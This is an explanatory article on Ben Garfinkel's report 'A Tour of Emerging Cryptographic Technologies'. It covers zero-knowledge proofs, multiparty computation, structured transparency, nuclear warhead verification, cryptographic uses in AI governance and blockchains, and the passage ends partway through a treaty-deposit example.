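# Ben Garfinkel's "A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies" and its bearing on AI governance

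## The report and the cryptography it explains

Cryptography is the study of techniques for encoding, protecting and authenticating data. Its oldest use is to keep messages secret. Since the late 1970s, researchers have added tools for other tasks, such as proving a claim without revealing the evidence, or computing a result from numbers that nobody doing the computing can see. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, by Ben Garfinkel, explains these tools to readers with no mathematical background and discusses how they might change politics. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published the 92-page report in May 2021.

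### Origin, plan and verdict

The report began as a follow-up to the Institute's December 2016 workshop on blockchains, which are services copied across many computers that together keep a tamper-evident log. The participants included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the Ethereum blockchain. By his own account, Garfinkel was a complete non-expert when he started. He wrote most of the text in 2017 and made only modest revisions before publication because he thought the text, which dealt with principles and limits, had aged well.

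In a surviving earlier version, *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential Long-Term Consequences*, Garfinkel (2017) covered eleven technologies and eight predictions. He left out secure multiparty computation and functional encryption, mainly for lack of space, so homomorphic encryption was the only method of computing on secret data that he explained. The 2021 version adds the two missing methods. This affects the argument because Garfinkel now thought that multiparty computation might do most of what people had hoped homomorphic encryption would do, and far more efficiently. He also dropped the separate prediction that borders would matter less, and moved the discussion of AI from the body to an appendix.

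The published report has three main parts. The first explains thirteen technologies, from public-key encryption to multiparty computation. The second takes up seven possible consequences:

- surveillance agencies could lose access to channels they rely on;
- surveillance that respects privacy could become feasible;
- states and firms could verify agreements with less intrusion;
- forgery could become easier to combat;
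- banks, technology companies, voting authorities and similar institutions could shrink;
- people could solve collective action problems that existing institutions cannot;
- organisations run largely by code on a blockchain could emerge.

Garfinkel chose these predictions for how much they would matter if they came true, and he warns that there are sometimes strong reasons to doubt them. The third part describes six roadblocks. One is that computing on confidential data is inefficient. The other five concern blockchains: difficulty handling many users, restrictive regulation, possible insecurity, the shortcomings of smart contracts (agreements carried out largely by computer code), and the possibility that existing institutions are already good enough. The three-page appendix lists seven ways progress in AI and cryptography might affect each other.

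Garfinkel thinks it is premature to predict that any of these technologies will change the world as much as earlier cryptography did. Codebreaking helped to shorten the Second World War, and encryption made it possible to shop and bank over the internet. He also sets no limit on the potential impact of blockchain technology, which was only a dozen years old when he published.

### Hashes and commitments

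A hash function turns any piece of data into a code of fixed length, called a hash. Anyone can quickly compute the hash of a file, and a small change to the file produces a very different hash. But nobody has a feasible way to find a file that produces a chosen hash, or two files that produce the same hash. Garfinkel compares hashes to fingerprints.

These properties let a hash serve as a commitment, a short code that ensures the owner of a piece of data cannot later change it without being detected. A scientist can publish the hash of a result today and the result itself next year. Readers can then hash the result and compare the two codes. If they match, the scientist had the result when the first hash was published. WikiLeaks has posted hashes of documents on Twitter before releasing them, and in at least one case the released files did not match the hashes.

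Garfinkel's claim that a hash gives away nothing else about the data holds only when the data is hard to guess. If a sealed vote is either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the data before hashing, and to reveal the string along with the data.

One hash can also represent a large collection. In a Merkle tree, the owner hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To show later that an item belonged to the collection, the owner reveals the item and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. For a million items, this takes about twenty hashes, and the other items stay private.

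### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garfinkel illustrates this with an example in which Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls without telling him the number.

1. Alice fills a bucket with a number of balls that only she knows, say 230.
2. She announces how many balls the bucket will hold once either cup goes in. If each cup holds 12, she announces 242.
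3. Bob picks one of the two cups at random, and its contents go into the bucket.
4. Alice shows Bob how many balls the bucket now holds.

If the cups hold different numbers, the two possible totals differ, and her announcement can match at most one of them. So if Alice's claim is false, she passes a round with probability at most 1/2. The probability that she passes *k* rounds, each with a fresh secret number in the bucket, is at most (1/2)^*k*, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. Bob sees only the totals. He cannot tell whether a total of 242 is 12 plus 230 or 30 plus 212, provided that Alice draws her secret number from a range much wider than the range of numbers a cup could hold.

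By cryptographers' exact test, a session "reveals nothing else" if Bob could have written a convincing record of it by himself. He could do that here by tossing a coin for each choice of cup and making up plausible totals. For the same reason, the record is worthless as evidence to anyone else. An outsider cannot rule out that Alice and Bob agreed on the cups beforehand, a weakness Garfinkel noted in the 2017 version.

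A zero-knowledge proof involves a statement *X*, a witness *w* and a check *V*. The witness is the information that would ordinarily prove the statement, and *V*(*X*, *w*) returns "yes" when it does. In Garfinkel's example, the statement is that a drawing of points joined by lines contains a path along the lines that visits every point exactly once. The witness is such a path, and the check is to follow it and confirm that it visits each point once. Ordinarily the prover would give *w* to the verifier, who would run the check, but in a zero-knowledge proof she shows that she has a *w* that passes without revealing it.

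Paths and points are a toy example, but any statement that is practical to prove at all also has a zero-knowledge proof. For example, a company could publish a commitment to a database and then prove that a particular program, run on the committed data, gives a particular output. The database is the witness, and the check consists of hashing it, comparing the hash with the commitment and running the program.

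A proof that requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages convinces one verifier at a time. With a zk-SNARK, a type of proof that dates from 2010, the prover instead publishes a short proof that anyone can check. In Groth16, a widely used scheme, a proof is 128 bytes. The cryptocurrency Zcash, launched in 2016, uses zk-SNARKs to let users prove that a payment is valid without publishing the sender, recipient or amount.

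One drawback of proof schemes such as Groth16 is that they need a trusted setup. Before anyone can make or check proofs, somebody must generate public parameters from secret random numbers, which practitioners call "toxic waste". Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs of false statements. Developers therefore split the job among many people, who each contribute randomness and then destroy it. The result is safe if at least one of them is honest. According to Baghery (2025), in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau*, this shared procedure has become the main answer to worries about the setup.

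Developers can still get the setup wrong. In February 2026 two live services turned out to have skipped its last step, so their software accepted forged proofs. *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, puts the loss at one service at about $5,000. Well-meaning hackers emptied the other, which held well over a million dollars, before a thief could. The mathematics of the proofs was sound in both cases. A related type of proof, the zk-STARK, needs no trusted setup, but as of 2018 its proofs took up about a thousand times more storage space.

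### Secure multiparty computation and secret sharing

Secure multiparty computation, or MPC, lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret. Garfinkel's first illustration is a dating app. Two people each enter "interested" or "not interested", and they learn of a match only if both are interested, so someone who enters "not interested" learns nothing about the other person's answer. This works because both users trust the app with their answers. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed that two people can get the same result without a trusted third party, and later work extended this to any joint computation among any number of parties.

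Many MPC systems are based on secret sharing, which splits data into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. Suppose two people hold the numbers 40 and 25, and want three computing parties to add them without seeing them. All sums are modulo 101, meaning the remainder after dividing by 101. The first person picks two shares at random, 17 and 60, and chooses 64 as the third so that the three add up to 141, which leaves a remainder of 40. The second person splits 25 into 90, 5 and 31 in the same way. Each computing party receives one share of each number and adds the two.

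| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Combined, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 40 | 17 | 60 | 64 | 40 |
| Shares of 25 | 90 | 5 | 31 | 25 |
| Sum of the shares held | 6 | 65 | 95 | 65 |

Party A gets 6 because 17 + 90 = 107, and 107 − 101 = 6. The three results add up to 166, and subtracting 101 gives 65, the correct total. (Party B's result is also 65, but that is a coincidence.) No computing party has learned either input. Even if A and B combine their shares of the first number, 17 and 60, they can't work out that number, because every number from 0 to 100 fits with exactly one possible third share.

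Addition is easy because each party can work alone until the end. To multiply two shared numbers, the parties must exchange messages, and comparing the numbers takes even more work.

If A, B and C pool their shares, they recover both inputs. Some protocols protect the data as long as one party is honest, while others need an honest majority. A computing party might also compute incorrectly, on purpose or by accident, and stricter protocols let outsiders check the work against a trustworthy public log. No protocol can hide what the result reveals. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) therefore defines the guarantee as learning no more than one can infer from the result alone. In the example, if the person who supplied 40 learns that the total is 65, they can subtract to find the other number.

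Garfinkel judges that the first economically significant use of MPC was an auction among Danish sugar beet farmers in January 2008. Talviste, of the Estonian company Cybernetica, also calls it the first large-scale practical application. Danish farmers held contracts to deliver beets to Danisco, the only processor in the country. When the European Union cut its support for sugar beets, the contracts needed to move to the farms where production paid best. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* why an ordinary auction would not work. A bid shows how productive a farm is and how well it is doing, which Danisco could have used when renegotiating prices. But an auction without Danisco was also unacceptable, because it administered the contracts and some of them secured farmers' debts to it. Hiring a consultancy as a trusted auctioneer would have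 been very expensive.

The solution was an auctioneer made of three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and the research project. About 1,200 bidders took part. Each stated how much they would buy or sell at every possible price, and sent this to the servers in encrypted form, as shares. The servers added up supply and demand at each price, much as in the example above but modulo a far larger prime number. They then looked for the price at which the two were closest. Supply rises with the price and demand falls, so the servers could start in the middle of the list, compare the totals, discard half the prices and repeat; a thousand possible prices need only about ten comparisons. At the end they revealed one market price and the amount each bidder would trade at it. (Garfinkel describes a winning bid for each item, which is not quite how this auction worked.)

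No single server could read the bids, but any two of the three could have pooled their shares and done so. The designers also assumed that all three servers would follow the protocol. Bogetoft and colleagues judged these limits acceptable because nobody suspected the others of cheating, and because no organisation wanted the responsibility of storing the bids. Of the farmers surveyed, 78% agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important.

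### Homomorphic and functional encryption

MPC needs several parties that stay in contact, but two forms of encryption let a single party compute on data it cannot read. Both build on public-key encryption, in which each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for that user, and a private key, which decrypts it.

Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data while it stays encrypted. RSA, a public-key scheme from the 1970s, shows the principle in miniature. To encrypt a number with a toy version of RSA, raise it to the power 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. To decrypt, raise to the power 7 and again keep the remainder; the 7 is the private key. Encrypting 2 gives 8, and encrypting 7 gives 13. A server that sees only 8 and 13 multiplies them and gets 104, which leaves 5. The owner of the private key decrypts 5 and gets 14, which is 2 × 7. The server has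 done the multiplication without learning the inputs or the answer. (Numbers this small offer no security, and real systems do not use RSA in this bare form.)

RSA in this form can multiply encrypted numbers but not add them. A fully homomorphic scheme can do both without limit, so it can run any computation on encrypted data. Craig Gentry invented the first one in 2009. One of Garfinkel's examples is an online medical service that looks for health risks in a customer's DNA. The customer encrypts the data and keeps the private key. The service analyzes the encrypted data and returns an encrypted result that only the customer can read. The obstacle is fully homomorphic encryption's very large overhead, the factor by which a protection multiplies the computing a task needs. The encryption also gives the customer no proof that the service ran the right analysis.

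Functional encryption, a concept from 2010, lets someone with a special key learn the result of one chosen function of encrypted data, in readable form, and nothing more. The setup produces a public key and a master private key. Anyone can encrypt data *x* with the public key. (Garfinkel twice says mistakenly that the master key is used for this.) The holder of the master key can issue a special key for a chosen function *f*, and whoever has that key can compute *f*(*x*) from the encrypted data. A hospital could store its patients' records this way and give each category of staff a key for the information their work requires. A billing clerk, for example, might see what a patient owes but no diagnosis.

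In functional encryption, users must trust whoever holds the master key, because that person can issue a key for any function, including one that returns the whole record. Someone with several of these keys learns the output of each key's function. Functional encryption can be much more efficient than fully homomorphic encryption for many functions, but Garfinkel found that few researchers had tried to put it into practice.

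Garfinkel thinks the four tools for secret data share a purpose, which he calls structured transparency. It means precise control over who learns which facts, when they learn them, and how they can use them. The tools differ in whom they keep information from and whom they require people to trust.

| Tool | What it hides | From whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The witness | The verifier | A statement that a program can check; for many zk-SNARKs, a trusted setup |
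| Secure multiparty computation | Each input, except what the result gives away | The other participants and the computing parties | Enough computing parties that do not collude, and communication between them |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data and the result | The party that does the computing | A key holder to decrypt the result, and a great deal of computing power |
| Functional encryption | Everything about the data except one chosen function | The holder of the special key | Someone trustworthy to hold the master key |

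## The case for oversight that exposes less

A police officer who searches a bag for weapons sees everything else in it too. An auditor looking for fraud also reads the accounts that are in order. Garfinkel accepts that privacy and security conflict in such cases, but sees no fundamental reason they must. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog that is always right shows its handler whether a bag contains explosives and nothing else about the contents. Garfinkel thinks technology may make this kind of inspection possible in many more settings.

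He had made the general case a few months earlier with four co-authors, including the machine learning researcher Andrew Trask and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, took the name "structured transparency" from a suggestion by Eric Drexler, but they consider the aim ancient. In a secret ballot, for example, the public learns the totals and nobody learns how anyone else voted. The paper leaves open who ought to know what, since communities with different values will disagree. It deals with how to enforce a choice once somebody has made it, and describes three problems that get in the way:

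- **The copy problem.** Whoever receives information can reuse it or pass it on, and the sender has no technical means of stopping them.
- **The bundling problem.** It is hard to share one fact without sharing others, often because the others make it credible. A driving licence proves its holder's age, but a date of birth cut out of the licence proves nothing.
- **The recursive oversight problem.** An overseer brought in to prevent misuse gets to see the information as well, so somebody has to watch the overseer.

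Trask and colleagues think digital tools can often solve the bundling and oversight problems but can only reduce the harm from copying. They divide structured transparency into five components, which they illustrate using the example of a letter.

| Component | What it guarantees | In a letter | Tools that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without being able to read it | The envelope | MPC, homomorphic encryption |
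| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work back to the inputs | The writer leaves out sensitive details | Differential privacy, which adds random noise to results |
| Input verification | The recipient can check that information comes from a source they trust | The signature | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the processing ran as agreed | The wax seal | Zero-knowledge proofs, combined with input privacy |
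| Flow governance | Those with a stake in the information control any change in its use | A safe that only the recipient can open | MPC among parties chosen to share control |

A system can provide some of these components but not others. The MPC addition of 40 and 25, for instance, has input privacy but not output privacy, because each person can subtract their own number from the total to find the other's.

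### A search that returns only a list of suspects

Garfinkel argues that as AI improves, software will take over more of the surveillance work of human analysts, such as recognising faces in video or noticing suspicious payments. He adds that whatever software can do with readable data, it can in principle do with data that stays secret. Intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency already restrict what individual analysts may look up, but Garfinkel considers this weaker protection than keeping the data secret, because the agency still holds the readable data and the public depends on its self-restraint.

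To illustrate how far the idea might go, he adapts a proposal of Trask's into a protocol for mass surveillance:

1. Technology companies each keep their own users' data, and no government agency collects it.
2. An agency builds a classifier, a program that picks out people who seem to be involved in a certain crime. A simple one might look for phones that were near several linked crime scenes, and a more ambitious one might read private messages. The agency tests it on data about known offenders and law-abiding people.
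3. An independent auditor confirms that the classifier wrongly flags no more than a permitted share of innocent people, and keeps checking this once the classifier is in use.
4. The agency and the companies run an MPC. The companies' inputs are their data, and the agency's input is the classifier. Only the agency receives the result, which is a list of suspects.
5. The agency can ask the companies for more data about the people on the list, if a judge approves.

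Garfinkel calls this infeasible today and treats it as a limiting case. Running a classifier under MPC would take many times more computing resources. The companies must also be able to read their users' data, which rules out end-to-end encrypted messages.

Accuracy is a further obstacle, especially for rare crimes. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 100 offenders, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 offenders and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be offenders. For even half of them to be offenders, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. A legal limit on false alarms, as in step 3, can therefore sound strict and still allow a list made up almost entirely of innocent people.

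Garfinkel acknowledges that classifiers are not yet accurate enough to detect most crimes, especially terrorism. This inaccuracy also weakens the legal argument he sketches for the United States, where the Supreme Court has held that using a sniffer dog is not a "search" as long as the dog is accurate enough and reports only unlawful activity. Narrow searches, such as comparing phone records to find people who were near several linked crime scenes, are more promising because few innocent people will match and software can already make the comparison.

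The public would also have to trust the auditor, which is the recursive oversight problem again. Garfinkel's remedy is a protocol for "accountable algorithms" designed by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll. It is meant for institutions that use an algorithm to decide, for example, whom to search or whose taxes to audit. The institution uses zk-SNARKs to prove that each decision came from an approved algorithm. The people affected can check this without learning how the algorithm works, and the auditor can check it without seeing the decisions or anyone's personal data. The proof cannot show that the algorithm is fair or that the data about a person was true.

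### The Estonian tax prototype

The most noteworthy practical attempt Garfinkel found was a system for detecting tax fraud in Estonia. In 2013 the country's Tax and Customs Board estimated that evasion of value-added tax cost over €220 million a year. The government proposed that companies report their transactions with every partner they traded more than €1,000 with in a month, so that software could compare what buyers and sellers declared. The president blocked the law, objecting to the burden on companies and to a database of almost all of Estonia's business secrets. A traders' association feared that tax officials might take copies of the database to jobs in the private sector.

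Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, describe a prototype that would have removed the need for a readable database. Each company would split its figures into secret shares and send them to three servers, run by the tax board, the traders' association and a state registry centre. The servers would then run three tests:

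- If a buyer declares €10,000 of purchases from a seller who declares only €8,000 of sales to that buyer, the buyer is a risk.
- If the invoices a company lists add up to much less than its total declared sales (below 30%, say), the company is a risk.
- If a company is a risk, its trading partners may be too.

Tax officers would see only the resulting risk scores, and could then ask for the records of the companies at risk.

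The developers estimated that the prototype could process a month of Estonian data, about 50 million transactions, in ten days on €20,000 worth of hardware. The board was used to processing tax returns in three days, so it had some concern about the speed, though not the cost. It accepted that the privacy guarantees were better than those of existing technology, but its analysts objected that the board would have to show its fraud tests to the traders' association, because in efficient MPC systems everyone who runs a server has to know what the servers are computing. Garfinkel's protocol would solve this problem by making the classifier a secret input too, but hiding the algorithm as well as the data takes far more computing.

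The president did not block a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare, and the board then built an unencrypted system. The same MPC software was, however, used on real government records in 2015. *Students and Taxes* (2016) describes how statisticians linked Estonian tax and university records to study whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time, a question that involves no fraud tests to keep secret.

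### Apple's plan to scan photos

Even a system that works perfectly can serve bad ends. Garfinkel warns that privacy-preserving surveillance would help enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones. Where privacy concerns stand in the way of enforcing an unjust law, removing those concerns does harm. Trask and colleagues make a similar point about companies, which could train an algorithm on people's online activity without seeing that activity and still use the results to manipulate them.

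In August 2021, three months after Garfinkel's report, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a code that usually stays the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. It would compare this code with a list of codes supplied by child protection organisations. The comparison would use private set intersection, a technique for finding the items that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. The phone's owner would not be able to read the list or find out whether a photo matched.

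Apple would not learn of individual matches either. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each photo, and each voucher for a matching photo would give Apple one share of a secret key. Apple would need shares from about 30 matches to open those vouchers. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report the account if they confirmed the matches. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Searching for known images and requiring many matches avoid much of the base-rate problem that a general crime classifier would face.

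Critics mainly objected that the same system could search for anything. Users had no way to see which pictures the codes stood for, and a government might order Apple to add images of political protest. Apple replied that it would refuse such orders and use only codes supplied by at least two organisations in different countries. Within two weeks, developers had extracted the hash function from Apple's software and produced two unrelated images with the same code. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan, which it postponed in September 2021 and dropped in December 2022. The following year Apple gave reasons similar to its critics' objections, including the danger that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. In the terms of Trask and colleagues, the design offered strong input privacy, but much of the dispute was about flow governance, which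 here meant who could change the list of codes and who could stop them.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Agreements between states raise the same difficulty as surveillance. Each side wants evidence that the other is complying, but an inspection can reveal much more than that. Inspectors who check on chemicals may see a company's trade secrets, and a state that watches a rival dismantle a weapon may learn how the weapon works. Garfinkel notes that the risk of revealing such secrets can rule out an agreement that would otherwise benefit both sides.

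His main example is nuclear warheads. Past agreements between the United States and Russia provided for the verified destruction of missiles and bombers, but not of warheads. To verify the destruction of warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. An older solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead in full but shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain that the device's complexity makes it difficult for the host to be sure that it leaks nothing and for the inspector to be sure that nobody has rigged it.

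In 2014 the same three researchers published *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, in which no device ever records the sensitive data. The inspection resembles an X-ray, with neutrons passing through an object onto a bank of detectors. A plain image would give away the design, so the host hides it in advance. The version that Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) describe in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* works like this:

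1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, for example from a missile in active service, where it is likely to be genuine.
2. The two sides agree on a total count for every detector, say 1,000.
3. In private, the host preloads sets of detectors with the "negative" of a genuine warhead's image. Where a genuine warhead would add 300 counts, the host preloads 700.
4. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under inspection.
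5. Both objects are exposed to the same number of neutrons, and both sides read the detectors.

If the object matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,000. The inspector could have predicted that count, so she learns only that the object matches. If a fake lets through 400 neutrons at some point instead of 300, the detector there shows 1,100. Counts of this size typically vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a difference of 100 is unlikely to be chance.

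A host could try to hide the fake by preloading 600 instead of 700, but cannot know which set the inspector will put behind the fake. With one reference and one fake, the host escapes detection half the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. With *n* objects, all fake except the reference, the host's chance of escaping detection is at most 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*β*, where *β* is the highest chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. For ten objects and *β* = 0.1, that is 19% per round. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatched set no longer hides the image.

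Garfinkel writes that the 2014 paper showed the method can verify a real warhead, but the paper's evidence came from calculations. Philippe and colleagues then tested the method on small cubes of aluminium and steel. The matching arrangement gave the flat result the theory predicts. Three of the four altered arrangements stood out clearly, but the fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, gave a borderline result.

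Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, point out that the fast neutrons used in that method do not distinguish well between isotopes, so a host might pass off reactor-grade plutonium as weapons-grade. They instead used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies, and disguised the result with a filter whose composition only the host knows. Using molybdenum and tungsten in place of two plutonium isotopes, they detected wrong mixtures in about five minutes. But the host would have to take the warhead apart first, because its explosives block most of the slower neutrons.

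*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on real uranium. The test combined a filter with a counter made of about 500 simple electronic parts, which both sides could inspect far more easily than a computer chip. The counter shows only how many neutrons arrive in two agreed time windows. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium, or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They note that no state has ever tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state.

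All these methods check only the objects that the host presents, so a state could keep other warheads hidden. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes keeping records through sealed declarations. A state would commit to data about its warheads, reveal an entry only when challenged, and prove in zero knowledge that its updates follow the treaty. But a declaration cannot show that the state declared every warhead. Garfinkel observes that zero-knowledge proofs cannot prove anything that ordinary proofs can't, and that it is much harder to prove that something exists nowhere in a country than to prove that it exists.

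### What Garfinkel and his co-authors proposed for AI

Garfinkel makes three brief suggestions about checking or securing AI systems. The first concerns agreements about algorithms, such as the ones used in autonomous weapons, voting systems or decisions that affect human rights. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that only algorithms with approved features are in use, much as in Kroll's protocol. This works only for features that a program can check, which might include "counts every ballot once" but not "is safe".

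His second suggestion is that if AI creates dangers that call for international agreements, zero-knowledge proofs and computing on confidential data might let states verify compliance without sharing too much sensitive information. He gives no protocol for this, and does not discuss how an inspector would measure the computing power a developer uses or find out what happened during a system's training.

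The third suggestion, from an essay by Trask, is to train AI systems under fully homomorphic encryption, using encrypted data or encrypted virtual environments. The system could read only encrypted inputs and give only encrypted outputs. Its developers could keep testing it in its encrypted environment, but a thief without the key could not use it, and nobody could release it before decrypting it. The scheme is practical only if the computational overhead of the encryption falls far enough. Whoever holds the key would also decide whether to release the system.

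Garfinkel and Trask returned to the subject two years later. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, add an "edit problem" to the earlier three: whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on. A company could, for instance, change an AI model after an audit. The paper, which has Garfinkel and Trask among its four authors, proposes five uses:

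- **Outside scrutiny.** Researchers could test a company's model without receiving a copy of it. The company would prove which version they tested and that it ran their tests unaltered.
- **Proof of audit.** A public registry would list audited models, and users would get cryptographic evidence that their answers come from the audited version.
- **Private monitoring.** The owner of a model used in a therapy app could check that it follows quality guidelines without reading anyone's conversations.
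- **Shared control.** Groups that pool data, computing power or talent to build a model could govern it jointly. Data owners could also make access to their data conditional on the developer sharing information about accidents.
- **Faster regulation.** Auditors could run tests on a model in its owner's cloud and record the results. The maker of an educational app could then confirm that the exact version it uses has approval for children.

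Bluemke and colleagues argue that these uses need much of the same software, and that developers should agree on open standards before incompatible products become established. They describe possible uses and report no experiments. As an example of outside scrutiny, they cite a project by Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. The project planned to let independent researchers audit the two companies' recommendation algorithms using PySyft, a software library for structured transparency.

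## The case for agreements without a trusted third party

Inspectors can show that a partner has broken an agreement, but somebody still has to enforce a penalty. Courts and banks usually do this within a country, but between countries there is often nobody who can. About half of Garfinkel's report concerns blockchains, which are of political interest largely because people hope they could enforce agreements without an institution that everyone has to trust.

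### How strangers keep a shared log

A payment service needs a complete record of payments in an agreed order, or people could spend the same money twice. A bank keeps this record on its own computers. On a blockchain, many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy. They add payments in batches called blocks, each with a header containing the top hash of a Merkle tree of its payments and the hash of the previous header. Changing an old payment would change its block's header, which would no longer match the hash in the next header, so anyone who knows the latest header can detect the change.

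The nodes also have to agree on which block comes next. On a consortium blockchain, a chosen group of organisations runs the nodes, and long-established methods keep the log correct as long as two-thirds of the nodes follow the rules. A permissionless blockchain lets anyone run a node. Simple voting would fail there, because one person could set up thousands of nodes, and strangers have no particular reason to vote honestly. Bitcoin, which went online in 2009, was the first system to overcome both problems. It ties influence to computing power, which is scarce, and rewards honest work:

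1. Users send signed payments to the network, usually with a fee.
2. Some nodes, called miners, collect valid payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle. They vary a number in the header until its hash falls below a target. Only trial and error works, so a miner with 10% of the computing power wins about 10% of the races.
3. The winner sends the block to the other nodes, which add it to their copies if everything in it is valid.
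4. The block pays the winner the fees and some new coins. This reward lasts only if other miners build on the block, so cheating usually wastes the work.
5. If two versions of the log compete, nodes follow the longer one. Users wait for several more blocks, about an hour's worth, before they treat a payment as final.

The wait matters because a cheat might secretly build a version of the log in which a payment never happened. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, calculated the probability that such a cheat ever catches up. If the cheat has a share *q* of the computing power, below one half, and is *z* blocks behind, the probability is (*q*/(1 − *q*))^*z*. A cheat with a quarter of the power who is six blocks behind has a chance of (1/3)^6, or 1 in 729. A cheat with more than half the power is certain to catch up eventually.

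This method is called proof of work. The main alternative is proof of stake, in which users deposit cryptocurrency, digital money whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. Users who deposit more get to propose blocks more often, and the system can take the deposits of users who cheat.

### Contracts that pay out by themselves

A blockchain can also run programs. Ethereum, launched in 2015, lets users write smart contracts of any kind. In one of Garfinkel's examples, two chess players each deposit money and submit their moves to a contract, which pays the winner. Neither has to trust the other to pay, and they need no court or escrow agent.

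A smart contract can act only on information recorded on the blockchain. If two people bet on tomorrow's temperature, someone has to report it. They could choose a friend to do this, or they could offer to pay each of several strangers whose answer is within a degree of the median. If the strangers cannot collude, each should expect the others to tell the truth, and so tell the truth too. Garfinkel found such systems too new and too little used to judge.

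A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, has a pool of assets, and its members use smart contracts to decide how to spend them. Moloch DAO, for example, funds blockchain projects. Its members vote on grants and new members, and the code carries out the result. A member who strongly opposes a grant can leave with a share of the pool. A DAO can operate across borders under pseudonyms, and no leader can stop its contracts from running.

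The argument that these technologies matter politically comes from the economics of transaction costs, the costs of making and keeping an agreement. People must find partners and information (search costs), settle terms (bargaining costs), and guard against cheating (commitment costs). Villagers who share a pasture would all gain from a limit on grazing, but may never agree on one if watching the field and punishing cheats costs too much. Smart contracts could lower commitment costs because payment doesn't depend on the losing party's willingness to pay.

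Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed using blockchains to address global collective action problems. Vitalik Buterin makes a more modest case in his essay *The Problem of Trust*. He accepts that large companies can earn trust, but points out that doing so is very expensive. A newcomer could earn it far more cheaply by writing an application that gives its developers no more power than its users. On this view, blockchains would mostly provide services that no trusted institution offers yet.

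Ralph Merkle, the cryptographer behind Merkle trees, makes the most far-reaching proposal, which he calls "DAO democracy". Citizens would report their satisfaction in a yearly poll and bet on how proposed laws would affect it. The laws that bettors expected to raise satisfaction the most would pass. A consortium blockchain would protect the record of bets. Garfinkel doubts that the plan needs new cryptography, since Merkle does not suggest using smart contracts to carry out the laws.

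Garfinkel looks for groups whose agreements fail today. People who want to fund a lobbying campaign could sign a contract that takes their donations only if enough others join. But a company like Kickstarter could already offer this, so something other than a lack of trust may be holding such groups back. A contract also cannot easily verify that someone attended a protest or became a vegetarian. People in countries with corrupt courts or failing currencies have more to gain, and some Venezuelans have moved savings into cryptocurrency. Criminals, who cannot sue each other, might benefit too, for example by committing to pay for stolen data.

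### Treaty deposits: an illustration

No higher authority holds governments to their promises, and this leads to some of the worst failures of cooperation, including arms races and wars. Treaty penalties often depend on the guilty state to punish itself. Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries that missed their greenhouse gas targets had to make deeper cuts later. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, withdrew in 2011.

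Some scholars have suggested that states pay deposits and get them back only if they comply with an agreement. Garfinkel adds that a smart contract could hold the money, so the parties wouldn't need a trusted banker. A state would lose its deposit if a quorum of other states, a group of paid reporters or a set of sensors found a violation.

The following numbers are invented to show how large a deposit would have to be. Suppose that cheating gains a state 30, that the judges catch a cheat with probability 0.6, and that they wrongly convict an honest state with probability 0.1. With a deposit *D*, a state that cheats expects 30 − 0.6*D*, and an honest one expects −0.1*D*. Honesty pays better when

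*D* > 30 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 60.

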